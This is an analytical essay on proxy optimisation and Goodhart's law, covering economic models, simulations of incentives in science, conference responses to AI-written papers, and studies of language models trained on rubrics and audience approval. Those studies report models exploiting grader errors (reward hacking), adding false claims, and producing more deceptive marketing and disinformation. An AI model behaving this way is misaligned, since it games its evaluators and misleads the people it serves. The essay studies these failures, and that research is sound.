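They also assume that the agent acts as if it gave each quality a certain weight. If wᵢ is the true importance of quality i, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the evaluation drives the agent, the agent's weights are

λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a graded quality, and (1 − λ)wᵢ for an ungraded one.

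If every w and r is 1 and λ is ½, the agent weights the graded task, a, at 1 and the ungraded task, b, at ½. This is the middle row of the table, where a = 8 and b = 2.

Wang and Huang prove that if returns diminish and every quality receives some effort, such an agent puts less effort into each ungraded quality than would be best, so the true value is lower than it could have been. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each quality to that quality's true weight, which they call the *distortion index*. It is always lowest for ungraded qualities. In the example, it is 1 for a and ½ for b.

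Developers could estimate the index before releasing a model by calculating how strongly the reward responds to each quality and asking experts how much each one matters. If the people who rate answers couldn't tell uncomfortable truths from pleasant errors, the reward would overweight user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the index would predict that the model will flatter users.

However, they wrongly state that a graded quality receives too little effort whenever its index is below 1. If the evaluation weighted *a* at 0.8 instead of 1, the agent's weights would be 0.9 and 0.5. The index for *a* would be 0.9, but the agent would still put 7.6 units into *a*, more than the ideal 5. Whether a quality receives too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities.

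The model has one agent and a fixed evaluation, so "equilibrium" here means the agent's best response to that evaluation. Nothing in the model prevents the designer from improving the evaluation, which would change the outcome. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the principal chooses the contract while anticipating how the agent will respond.

### What the result depends on

The proof of under-investment does not use the fifth axiom, and the second axiom is not enough by itself to establish the result. Suppose a grader reports a single number equal to √a + √b. Then K is 1 and N is 2, which satisfies the second axiom, but an agent that maximises this number divides its effort evenly and loses nothing.

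Wang and Huang consider a similar objection and reply that a single score discards most of the information about quality. That is true, but an optimiser only needs the score to show which of two outputs is better. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe a more damaging loss, in which a grader gives a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. A grader that measures every quality can also do harm if it weights them wrongly. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the assumed weights, which give ungraded qualities no reward.

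Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They prove that some loss remains under their assumptions, but not that it is large. If the grader in the example gave b 90 per cent of its proper weight, the true value would be 4.466 instead of 4.472, a loss of about 0.1 per cent. Designers might therefore correct nearly all of the distortion, even if they could never remove it completely.

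The fifth axiom supports a separate argument about AI agents that use tools. If every pair of tools adds a dimension, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools create at least 210. Developers who could test five dimensions per tool would cover 91 per cent of the 55 dimensions but only 48 per cent of the 210. Wang and Huang conclude that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks towards zero.

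That doesn't follow from their model. With 100 equally important qualities and the same square roots and weights as before, the agent loses 5.1 per cent of the achievable value if the grader covers 50 of them. If the grader covers only one, the loss is 0.5 per cent, because the agent puts too much effort into that quality and divides the rest evenly. With no grading, the loss would be zero, as with the teacher on a fixed wage.

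By contrast, an agent that cared only about its grade would lose 29 per cent if the grader covered 50 qualities and 90 per cent if it covered one. The danger of poor coverage therefore depends heavily on how much the agent values the qualities that nobody grades, which the theorem assumes it always values to some extent.

### When omitted features fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an optimiser whose only objective is a proxy. It describes the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Raising any feature uses up some of a limited budget. The proxy depends on only some of the features and rises whenever one of those rises. Both the proxy and the budget used change continuously with the features. If the optimiser settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible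 value.

To prove this, suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum when the proxy was at its maximum. The optimiser could lower that feature slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum. The argument needs a real trade-off between the features. If an omitted feature came automatically with a measured one, lowering it would free no resources.

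Minimising the omitted features isn't always harmful. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, illustrates this with two features, happiness x and beauty y. The true value of a state is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. In the best state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0.

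If both features start at 3, the optimiser reduces the total from 6 to 4.25. If both start at 2, it raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether the proxy did harm depends on how good the starting state was.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition for harm called compactness. It requires that the states within the resource limits and above any given level of true value form a closed and bounded set, even when the features' minimums are ignored. Under this condition, optimisation can push true value below any chosen level if some omitted feature can fall far enough.

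Neth objects that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It doesn't show that the feature can fall that far, and in the example beauty can't fall below 0. It also excludes any measure of value that has a minimum, although a proxy could clearly do harm even if there were a limit to how bad things could get.

Neth offers two replacements. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't reach a best state. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Maximising the proxy then leads to a worse state than doing nothing would. Both starting points in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the one with both features at 3 satisfies Actual Balance.

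Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it already includes the claim that minimising the feature would make things worse. It is still useful because it gives designers a condition to check. Neth also suggests stopping optimisation as soon as true value begins to fall, but admits that people may not notice in time. The theorem does not help with timing, because it describes only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there.

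*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, for very capable AI systems, any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy. But the proof uses an unnatural proxy, and according to the paper, most natural proxies that meet a strict standard are likely to be well aligned.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which almost any fixed objective based on outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. The paper describes a world where most outcomes are nearly worthless, so an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong objective does far more damage than one that acts at random. Under the same conditions, an agent whose ability is limited to the right degree produces valuable results. The main uncertainty is whether the objectives developers use in practice are wrong enough to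 meet these conditions.

### When over-optimising is useless and when it is harmful

A proxy that includes every quality that matters can still measure them with error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, again take the measure M to be the goal G plus an independent error. They select only candidates whose M exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. Under the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, the correlation between M and G among the candidates that pass falls to zero, and further selection becomes useless. Under the *strong* form, the correlation becomes negative, and further selection does harm.

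The difference depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which makes large ones rare, the expected value of G rises at first and then levels off. When an exponential error exceeds a given size, the average excess is the same whatever that size is. Good and bad candidates that pass a high bar therefore have the same expected score.

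Large errors are much more common under a power law. Suppose the probability density of an error of size x falls as 1/x⁵, and the bar is at 3. A worthless candidate, with G = 0, needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and its expected score if it passes is 4. A perfect candidate, with G = 1, needs an error of at least 2, and its expected score if it passes is about 3.7. Among candidates that pass, the worse ones now tend to score higher.

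As the bar rises further, the candidates' real merits hardly affect who passes. With the bar at 1,000, a worthless candidate is 99.6 per cent as likely to pass as a perfect one. The expected goal falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection, so over-optimising loses all the earlier gains but does no worse than a random choice.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can be when the measure has errors of this kind. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half of candidates may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much less strict if the goal can also take extreme values.

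Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal and change the definitions. In their benign form, the correlation disappears but the goal keeps rising towards its maximum. In their weak form, the expected goal stays below its maximum, and in their strong form, it falls to its minimum.

| Goal | Error | Effect of ever harder selection | Form in 2024 | Form in 2025 |
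|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent | Goal keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential, independent | Goal levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law, independent | Goal rises, then returns to average | Strong | Weak |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when the goal is low | Goal falls to its minimum | – | Strong |

In the last row, a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. If the errors start at 1 and the bar is at 10, the expected goal is roughly 1/100 when the density of the error falls as 1/x³, and roughly 1/1,000 when it falls as 1/x⁴. The outcome therefore depends both on how heavy the tail is and on whether large errors occur mainly where the goal is poor.

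These results bear on a common safeguard in language-model training, a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward's errors have light tails, the best policies reach ever higher true value as the penalty is relaxed. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future ones may not.

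### Language models trained on checklists

Developers now often reward language models with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for each question. A grader model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share marked as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak grader with a strong one and checked both against a panel of three leading models from different companies.

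The weak grader made mistakes that the trained model learned to exploit. During medical training, of the criteria that the weak grader newly credited, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent at the first check and 65 per cent by the end. With the strong grader, this share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

The rubric was still incomplete even with a better grader. After medical training with the strong grader, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent.

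| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This is what the multi-task model predicts. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics. The judges were AI models, which may share biases, and each setting had only one training run.

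In other experiments, the gap widened during training. In a medical test in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the independent score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one model's rating from its own grader rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while a separate reference grader's rating fell from 803 to 502. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had earlier found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

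Training on an incomplete rubric can still improve a model overall. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models. Its score rose from 61.75 to a peak of 70.79, then averaged 67.41 over the last third of training. The model lost part of its gain to over-optimisation but still scored higher than it had before training. Meanwhile, the total rubric score kept rising as the scores for conciseness fell.

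Xia and colleagues then tried to correct the reward. They grouped the criteria into broad qualities, compared answers on each quality separately, put the comparisons on a common scale and gave them equal weight. This raised the late average to 72.46. Averaging the raw scores for each quality instead lowered it to 64.76, because qualities with widely varying scores dominated the result.

Adding a reward model trained on general preferences and removing its overlap with the rubric raised the late average to 79.58. Most of this gain came from the preference model, since using it without any rubric gave 77.08. Arena-Hard also relies on overall preferences between answers, so the test may favour this kind of reward.

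Where questions have known answers, grading a small share of them against those answers can prevent a model's accuracy from collapsing. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator approve wrong solutions, and its accuracy collapsed late in training while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1 per cent of the questions prevented the collapse.

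## Researchers judged by publication counts

The global target is true and useful research, and the local proxy is the number of papers a researcher publishes. Researchers compete on that number for a limited supply of jobs and grants, and the winners train the next generation. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite figures for junior evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Those hired in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had published 22. Longer author lists may explain part of the rise. But a record that was average among the 2005 hires would have looked thin eight years later, however good the papers were.

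### Laboratories that never cheat

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 laboratories that report their results honestly and never change their methods. Each lab has a level of effort e, between 1 and 100, which represents the care it takes to avoid false positives. Care takes time, so in each time step a lab starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 · log₁₀ e

Only one new hypothesis in ten is true. A lab confirms a true hypothesis with probability W, its power, and wrongly confirms a false one with probability

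α = W / (1 + (1 − W) · e)

Journals accept every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With W at 0.8, the formulas give this expected output over 100 time steps.

| Effort | Studies | False-positive rate | True results published | False results published | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
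| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

A lab that puts in the least effort publishes almost nine times as many papers as a careful one. It even publishes more true results, because it works faster, but readers can't easily tell its 8 true results from its 60 false ones.

After every time step, the program draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the one with the most credit from its publications founds a new lab, which inherits its methods with occasional small random changes. All the labs started at an effort of 75. Over a million steps, average effort fell to a very low level and most published findings became false. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) notes that the outcome was qualitatively the same in a later version that didn't always choose the most successful lab, but made a lab's chance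 of founding another proportional to its credit.

### Selection and strategic choice

Average effort in this simulation falls because careful labs leave fewer successors, not because any lab lowers its own effort. In the multi-task effort model, by contrast, a teacher responds to a bonus by moving effort towards the tests.

The two processes need different remedies. If researchers use poor methods because they don't know better, or because they have calculated that it helps their careers, training them or changing their minds could improve research one person at a time. Under selection, a student who learns careful methods publishes less and so has fewer chances to pass them on. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that selection can even preserve honest misunderstandings of statistics that make positive results more likely.

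Some researchers also game the measures deliberately. Smaldino and McElreath describe an experiment in which researchers posted six fake papers that heavily cited their own work. Once Google had indexed the papers, the researchers' citation scores on Google Scholar rose dramatically. Such a trick may start with a cheat and then spread by selection, because those who use it do well and others copy them.

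### Replication and negative results

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication did not stop labs' effort from collapsing, even under conditions that should have helped it catch careless labs. Journals accepted all replications, each worth half as much as a new result, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing it. When Smaldino and McElreath fixed the share of replications at half of all studies, effort declined more slowly but fell just as far.

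With enough replication, careful labs can earn more on average than careless ones, but the careless labs that escape detection earn the most. Suppose five of the ten labs in a draw are careless, and each has a one-in-five chance of escaping detection. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, and if one does, a careless lab founds the next lab.

Kohrt and colleagues rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found an error in the original program. They reproduced four of the five main results, but not the fifth, which concerned labs that could inherit a tendency to replicate other labs' work. The original program ignored this inherited tendency and always used the starting rate of 1 per cent. In the rebuilt version, replication rose to nearly 100 per cent of studies after about 730,000 steps and then declined.

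At the starting effort, a replication earned a lab four times as much credit on average as testing a new hypothesis, even though a published replication received only half the credit. Labs could publish a replication whatever it found, while only 12.5 per cent of new hypotheses gave a publishable result. Leaving aside the penalties, new research brings more credit once effort drops below about 3.6, because more than half of new hypotheses then appear to be true. Effort fell throughout, so the labs were not becoming more careful, and Smaldino and McElreath's 2023 correction leaves their conclusions unchanged.

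Publishing negative results would change the incentive more directly. Some journals now accept registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal commits to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) extended the model to examine how common or prestigious negative results would have to be to change the incentive.

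Under the formulas above, even if journals gave full credit for every completed study, a careless lab at effort 1 would publish 100 papers while a careful lab published 62.5. The careless lab's advantage would shrink from almost ninefold to 1.6-fold but would not disappear, because careless work would still be quicker.

### Researchers who also care about the goal

Real methods do not seem to have deteriorated as far as the simulated ones. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power (the chance that a study detects a real effect) in social and behavioural science between 1960 and 2011. Average power for small effects was only 0.24 and had not risen, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had called for more powerful studies in 1962. It had not fallen either, so something may be stopping the decline.

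Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, proposes that this something is researchers' own wish to do good work. The model treats the proxy and the goal as two directions separated by an angle γ. Each agent has a practice angle θ, which is 0 if its methods serve only the proxy and γ if they point straight at the goal. With effort e, the agent produces

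proxy value = e · cos θ

goal value = e · cos(γ − θ)

The information in the proxy is cos γ, where γ is the angle between the proxy and the goal. It measures how much a unit of effort helps the goal when an agent aims only at the proxy. It is 1 for a perfect proxy, about 0.7 at 45° and 0 at 90°. Beyond 90° it is negative, so pursuing the proxy harms the goal.

Each round has two stages. In the first, the agents take turns to adjust their effort so as to maximise

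g · (goal value) + (reward from competition) − e²/t

where g is the strength of the agent's intrinsic motivation and t is its talent. The reward from competition depends on how far the agent's proxy value is above or below a survival threshold. If competition is set at 0.9, the threshold lies at the 90th percentile and only the top tenth of agents are winners. Falling short hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal margin of success pleases, a figure taken from psychological research on gains and losses. The curve flattens far from the threshold, so an agent who is a long way behind gains little by trying harder and may give up.

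In the second stage, each loser may be removed, with a probability of 10 per cent a round in the standard version. A randomly chosen winner fills each vacancy with a successor, who inherits the winner's practice angle, with a small random change, but not the winner's talent.

Without intrinsic motivation, selection pushes practices towards serving only the proxy. With g at 1 and γ at 45°, practices stopped short of that point, because agents whose practices served the goal any less got too little satisfaction from their work to put in a competitive effort.

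A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that each unit of proxy value is worth 1 to an agent, wherever the threshold is, and that g = 1, t = 10 and γ = 45°. The agent's best effort is then 5 · (cos(45° − θ) + cos θ).

| Practice angle | Effort | Proxy value | Goal value | Agent's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8.5 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| 11.25° | 9.1 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
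| 22.5° | 9.2 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 45° | 8.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |

Proxy value is highest at 11.25°, so selection favours that angle. Compared with an agent at 0°, an agent at 11.25° gets 2 per cent less proxy value from each unit of effort but works 6 per cent harder, because the work means more to it. If a unit of proxy value is worth k instead of 1, the favoured angle satisfies

tan 2θ = g · sin γ / (k + g · cos γ)

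Talent does not affect the resting point, which depends only on the angle between proxy and goal and on how strong intrinsic motivation is compared with the rewards of competition. If g is 0, θ is also 0.

The agents would be happiest at 22.5°, so the resting point is not a Nash equilibrium in practices. An agent that could choose its methods would change them. When Braganza let agents choose their practices as well as their effort, they settled at roughly twice the angle of the resting point (exactly twice in the simplified formula). Selection responds only to proxy value, whereas an agent who chooses also counts its own satisfaction. In this model, then, letting researchers act on their incentives does less damage than selecting among them, because conscience is one of those incentives.

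### What moves the resting point

Braganza varied one setting at a time, and then repeated the exercise from other starting values in more than 100 further runs.

| Setting | Range tested | Main effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and goal | 0–180° | Moves the resting point; lowers the best level of competition |
| Intrinsic motivation | 0–10 | More effort and less corrupted practices |
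| Competition | 0.1–0.9 | Practices reach the resting point sooner |
| Chance that a loser is removed | 0.001–1 | Practices reach the resting point sooner |
| Size of random changes in practice | 0–30° | More varied practices |
| Spread of talent | 0–6 | More varied effort |
| Number of agents | 10–500 | Less variation between runs |

Competition affects how hard agents work as well as how fast their practices change. With γ at 45° and no intrinsic motivation, output after 100 rounds was highest when competition was about 0.6. At lower levels agents had little reason to work hard, and at higher levels more of them gave up. Agents whose practices served the goal gave up first, even if they were talented. After 10,000 rounds with g at 1, practices settled at a similar angle whatever the level of competition, and output was highest when competition was about 0.2.

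Whoever runs the system can miss these harms by looking only at the proxy. When γ was 90°, proxy output peaked at a competition level of about 0.6, although much less competition would have served the goal better. When γ was above 90°, adding intrinsic motivation could lower the agents' proxy scores while improving their real contribution. A university that looked only at the scores would wrongly conclude that intrinsic motivation was bad for research.

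Nobody has measured γ or g for a real profession, so the model can be used to compare remedies but not to estimate how corrupted a given field is. Because it also gives every agent the same intrinsic motivation, it can't show whether competition drives out the people who care most. Losing them would weaken the force that stops the decline.

Braganza calls the resting state "lock-in", because it persists even though every agent values the goal and knows how poorly the system serves it. An earlier version of the paper, Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019), likens it to a public goods dilemma, in which each person gains by letting others contribute. Groups often sustain cooperation in such dilemmas by rewarding contributors and punishing free riders. Smaldino and McElreath doubt that researchers could do this on their own, because rigorous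 work adds to everyone's knowledge without raising anyone's publication count.

### Why proxies often fail only in part

In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and two colleagues, including Braganza (2023), offer a general account that covers brains and animals as well as institutions. They argue that a proxy comes under pressure whenever it captures the goal imperfectly and is used to hand out rewards or select winners. This pressure tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. They add that the failure is often only partial, as it was in Braganza's model.

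Intrinsic motivation can limit the failure, and so can selection at a higher level. A firm that pays bonuses for a useless measure wastes money, and its competitors may put it out of business. Braganza argues that academia as a whole faces no similar pressure. That seems slightly too strong, since countries and disciplines do compete for students and funding, but this competition is slow and relies partly on the same publication measures.

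A regulator can also replace a failing proxy, but agents may then adapt to the new one, so the regulator has to act again. John and colleagues call this the "proxy treadmill". In science the regulator may be slow to start because, as Braganza points out, successful scientists largely decide what counts as good science, and they owe their positions to the old measure.

The two conditions establish the direction of the pressure but not its strength, so replacing proxies may achieve more than the image of a treadmill suggests. If agents need ten years to learn to exploit a new proxy, replacing it every ten years might be well worth the effort. A new proxy might also be harder to satisfy without serving the goal. The treadmill is a serious problem mainly where agents adapt faster than regulators can.

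### When AI makes papers cheap

AI agents recently became much faster at theoretical computer science. A paper that solved a hard open problem used to be good evidence that its authors understood the problem, because they could hardly have solved it otherwise. The programme committee of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, writes in a document explaining its 2027 rules that AI tools have made it significantly easier to produce such papers without understanding the problem, the area or the reasons for studying it.

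STOC's committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 submissions a reasonable estimate for 2027, after about 800 in each of the two previous years. The public list showed 1,665, even though new rules limited each author to five submissions. The number under review may be smaller, because the conference treats a paper as withdrawn if its authors miss a later deadline for submitting a video.

Submissions have risen at other venues too. According to STOC's committee, they rose by 50 per cent in a year at SODA and by 66 per cent at ITCS, two other theory conferences. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000. The rise was smaller at the American Journal of Political Science, whose *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) reports 19 per cent more submissions than in 2025, and one scholar who sent in six manuscripts within four months.

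These figures don't isolate the effect of AI or show that the papers are bad, though growth this sudden in several places at once would be hard to explain without AI. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, most of the extra papers were false, whereas an AI-written proof may be correct. Whether the proxy has failed depends on the target. If the aim is to collect true theorems, a correct proof is valuable even if its authors can't explain it. But researchers also go to STOC to learn from one another, and the committee fears that speakers won't be able to answer basic questions about their own papers. It also expects many more mediocre submissions, and too many submissions overall to discuss properly.

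The committee responded by changing the submission requirements. Authors must put their names on their papers and make them public, and nobody may appear on more than five. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work. STOC's video instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. Authors and reviewers may use language models, but STOC's call for papers requires authors to disclose any substantial use.

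The limit of five again gives authors a reason to hold back weak papers, since each one uses up a place that a better paper could have had. However, the limit affects only prolific authors and does nothing about a growing number of people who submit one or two papers each. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines*, for a large computer-vision conference, also limit newcomers. They allow 25 papers per author, but only one if neither the author nor any co-author has the publication record needed to serve as a reviewer.

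The American Journal of Political Science now allows authors three submissions in any twelve months, with a fourth on request. Its editors expect to lose little, because they know of nobody in recent years who published more than three articles there within twelve months. They hope that authors will send their less suitable manuscripts to other journals. The limit makes sense for one journal but may not help journals in general, because some of the surplus goes to those without limits. A similar gap between local and global goals arises when drivers choose their own fastest routes.

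STOC's video is a more interesting change, because it tests understanding more directly than the paper does. It also takes up an author's time, which AI has not made less scarce. But it favours fluent speakers, and some authors could use AI to prepare the slides and organise the talk, then present a script they only half understand.

The committee may struggle to check the videos. Watching all 1,665 once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of its 99 members, and reviewers aren't required to watch any. If authors come to expect that nobody will watch, the video will become a formality. The committee describes all the new rules as experiments. One way to judge the video rule would be to see how well the chosen speakers answer unprepared questions at the conference in June 2027.

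## Language models that compete for audiences or share a reserve

A company that trains a language model on its customers' choices is optimising a local proxy, its own sales. The global target also requires that customers know what they are buying. A different problem arises when several models share a resource they all need and each protects its own supply. Researchers have recently simulated both situations. In the first, any harm falls mainly on the audience, while in the second the models themselves run short.

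### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

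The audience was also a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which played 20 characters, each with a short biography. Each character read two messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, a model writes two messages, the audience votes, and the model learns to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. *Text feedback* adds a second task, predicting what each audience member thought of the two messages.

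Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A model that had learned nothing would get 50 per cent of the votes, so El and Zou report the percentage points above 50 as the gain in sales, vote share or engagement. To detect misaligned content, they asked GPT-4o a fixed question about each message, such as whether it amounted to a deceptive business practice, and compared the percentage it flagged before and after training.

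The name comes from Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander uses Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for competition in which everyone has to sacrifice something they value to keep up with rivals who have already done so, and nobody can stop alone without falling behind. El and Zou's paper appeared in the 2026 programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

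### What the headline figures mean

In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent increase in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The first figure in each pair is in percentage points, while the second is a relative change in a rate that started low. Only the social-media pair comes from a single trained model.

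| Gain in audience | Model that made the gain | Increase in flagged messages | Model with that increase | Share flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, +6.3 | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +14.0% | Llama, text feedback | 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Votes, +4.9 | Llama, text feedback | +22.3% | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.70%, 6.97% |
| Engagement, +7.5 | Qwen, text feedback | +188.6% | Qwen, text feedback | 1.66%, 4.79% |

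The mismatch makes little difference for sales, because Llama with text feedback gained 5.9 points. It matters more for votes, where the Qwen model that produced 22.3 per cent more disinformation gained only 2.4 points.

The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three extra pitches in a thousand, and it comes entirely from one of the three times GPT-4o checked the pitches. In the other two checks, GPT-4o flagged the trained and untrained models at exactly the same rate. The social-media result is much firmer, because the rate was 1.6 to 1.8 per cent in every check before training and 4.7 to 4.9 per cent in every check afterwards.

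A message counted as "disinformation" if GPT-4o found any number or quantitative claim in it that was missing from the source. One post, for example, gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had said at least 78. This is a real error, but the check would miss a misleading post without numbers. El and Zou labelled 100 messages by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 88.

Flagged content increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and question. Both exceptions were for Llama on social media, where disinformation fell from 7.8 per cent to 6.6 per cent with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.5 per cent with text feedback. Both versions still gained engagement.

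El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more votes. Populist language and deceptive marketing again increased, by 19 and 18 per cent on average. But election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6 per cent. Social-media disinformation rose for only one of the four trained models. Training on approval can make a model less honest, but whether it does seems to depend on which audience gives the approval.

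The gain in sales also appeared with real people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the trained Llama model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 per cent. The simulated audience had chosen it 55.9 per cent of the time. El and Zou's significance test overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them. Still, the similar rates give some support to the simulation.

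### Whether the competitors are trapped

In this experiment, each model learned from comparisons between its own messages and then competed against its untrained version. No rival retrained in response. The experiment therefore shows what training on audience approval does to one model, which is similar to a single model over-optimising a rubric. This is evidence of a proxy gap, but a race to the bottom would also require an equilibrium between competitors.

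The sales figures suggest what one might look like. Suppose two sellers each choose between the untrained Llama model and the version trained with text feedback. Each cell gives the percentage of customers who choose seller 1, followed by the percentage who choose seller 2. The unequal splits come from El and Zou's test, and the equal ones follow from symmetry.

| | Seller 2: untrained | Seller 2: trained |
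|---|---|---|
| Seller 1: untrained | 50, 50 | 44, 56 |
| Seller 1: trained | 56, 44 | 50, 50 |

Each seller does better with the trained model whatever the other does, so both use it and still divide the customers equally. This is a Nash equilibrium, but it isn't Pareto-dominated if the sellers care only about their share of customers, because one can gain only what the other loses. If training cost the equivalent of 2 points of market share, both sellers would end up with 48 instead of 50, and a seller who stopped alone would drop to 44. That would be the kind of trap Alexander describes. Customers would also be worse off if the trained pitches misled them more often.

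But such a trap would force sellers to train, not necessarily to deceive. After text feedback, GPT-4o flagged 2.6 per cent of Llama's sales pitches. A pitch that wins every vote scores 50 points more than an even split, so even if every flagged pitch had done this, together they would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 points the model gained on average. By the same calculation, flagged posts account for at most 2.4 of the 7.5 points Qwen gained on social media.

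Most of the gain must therefore have come from messages that GPT-4o did not flag, though some of these may still have been misleading. If GPT-4o was mostly right, a seller could discard the flagged pitches and keep most of the advantage. However, GPT-4o found populist language in a quarter of the trained Llama model's campaign statements, which is enough to account for the whole gain in votes.

To test for an equilibrium, researchers would have to let the competing models adapt to each other. They could train two models in turn, each against the other's latest version, until neither gained from further training. They could then replace one with a model given the same amount of training but restricted to truthful messages. If the truthful model lost part of its audience, and could regain it only by misleading people, competition would be rewarding dishonesty.

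The test would also need customers who find out what they have bought. El and Zou's customers choose a product but never receive it, so they can't avoid a seller who misled them last time. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise fabricated claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. The test would be harder still if the messages gradually changed what the audience wanted.

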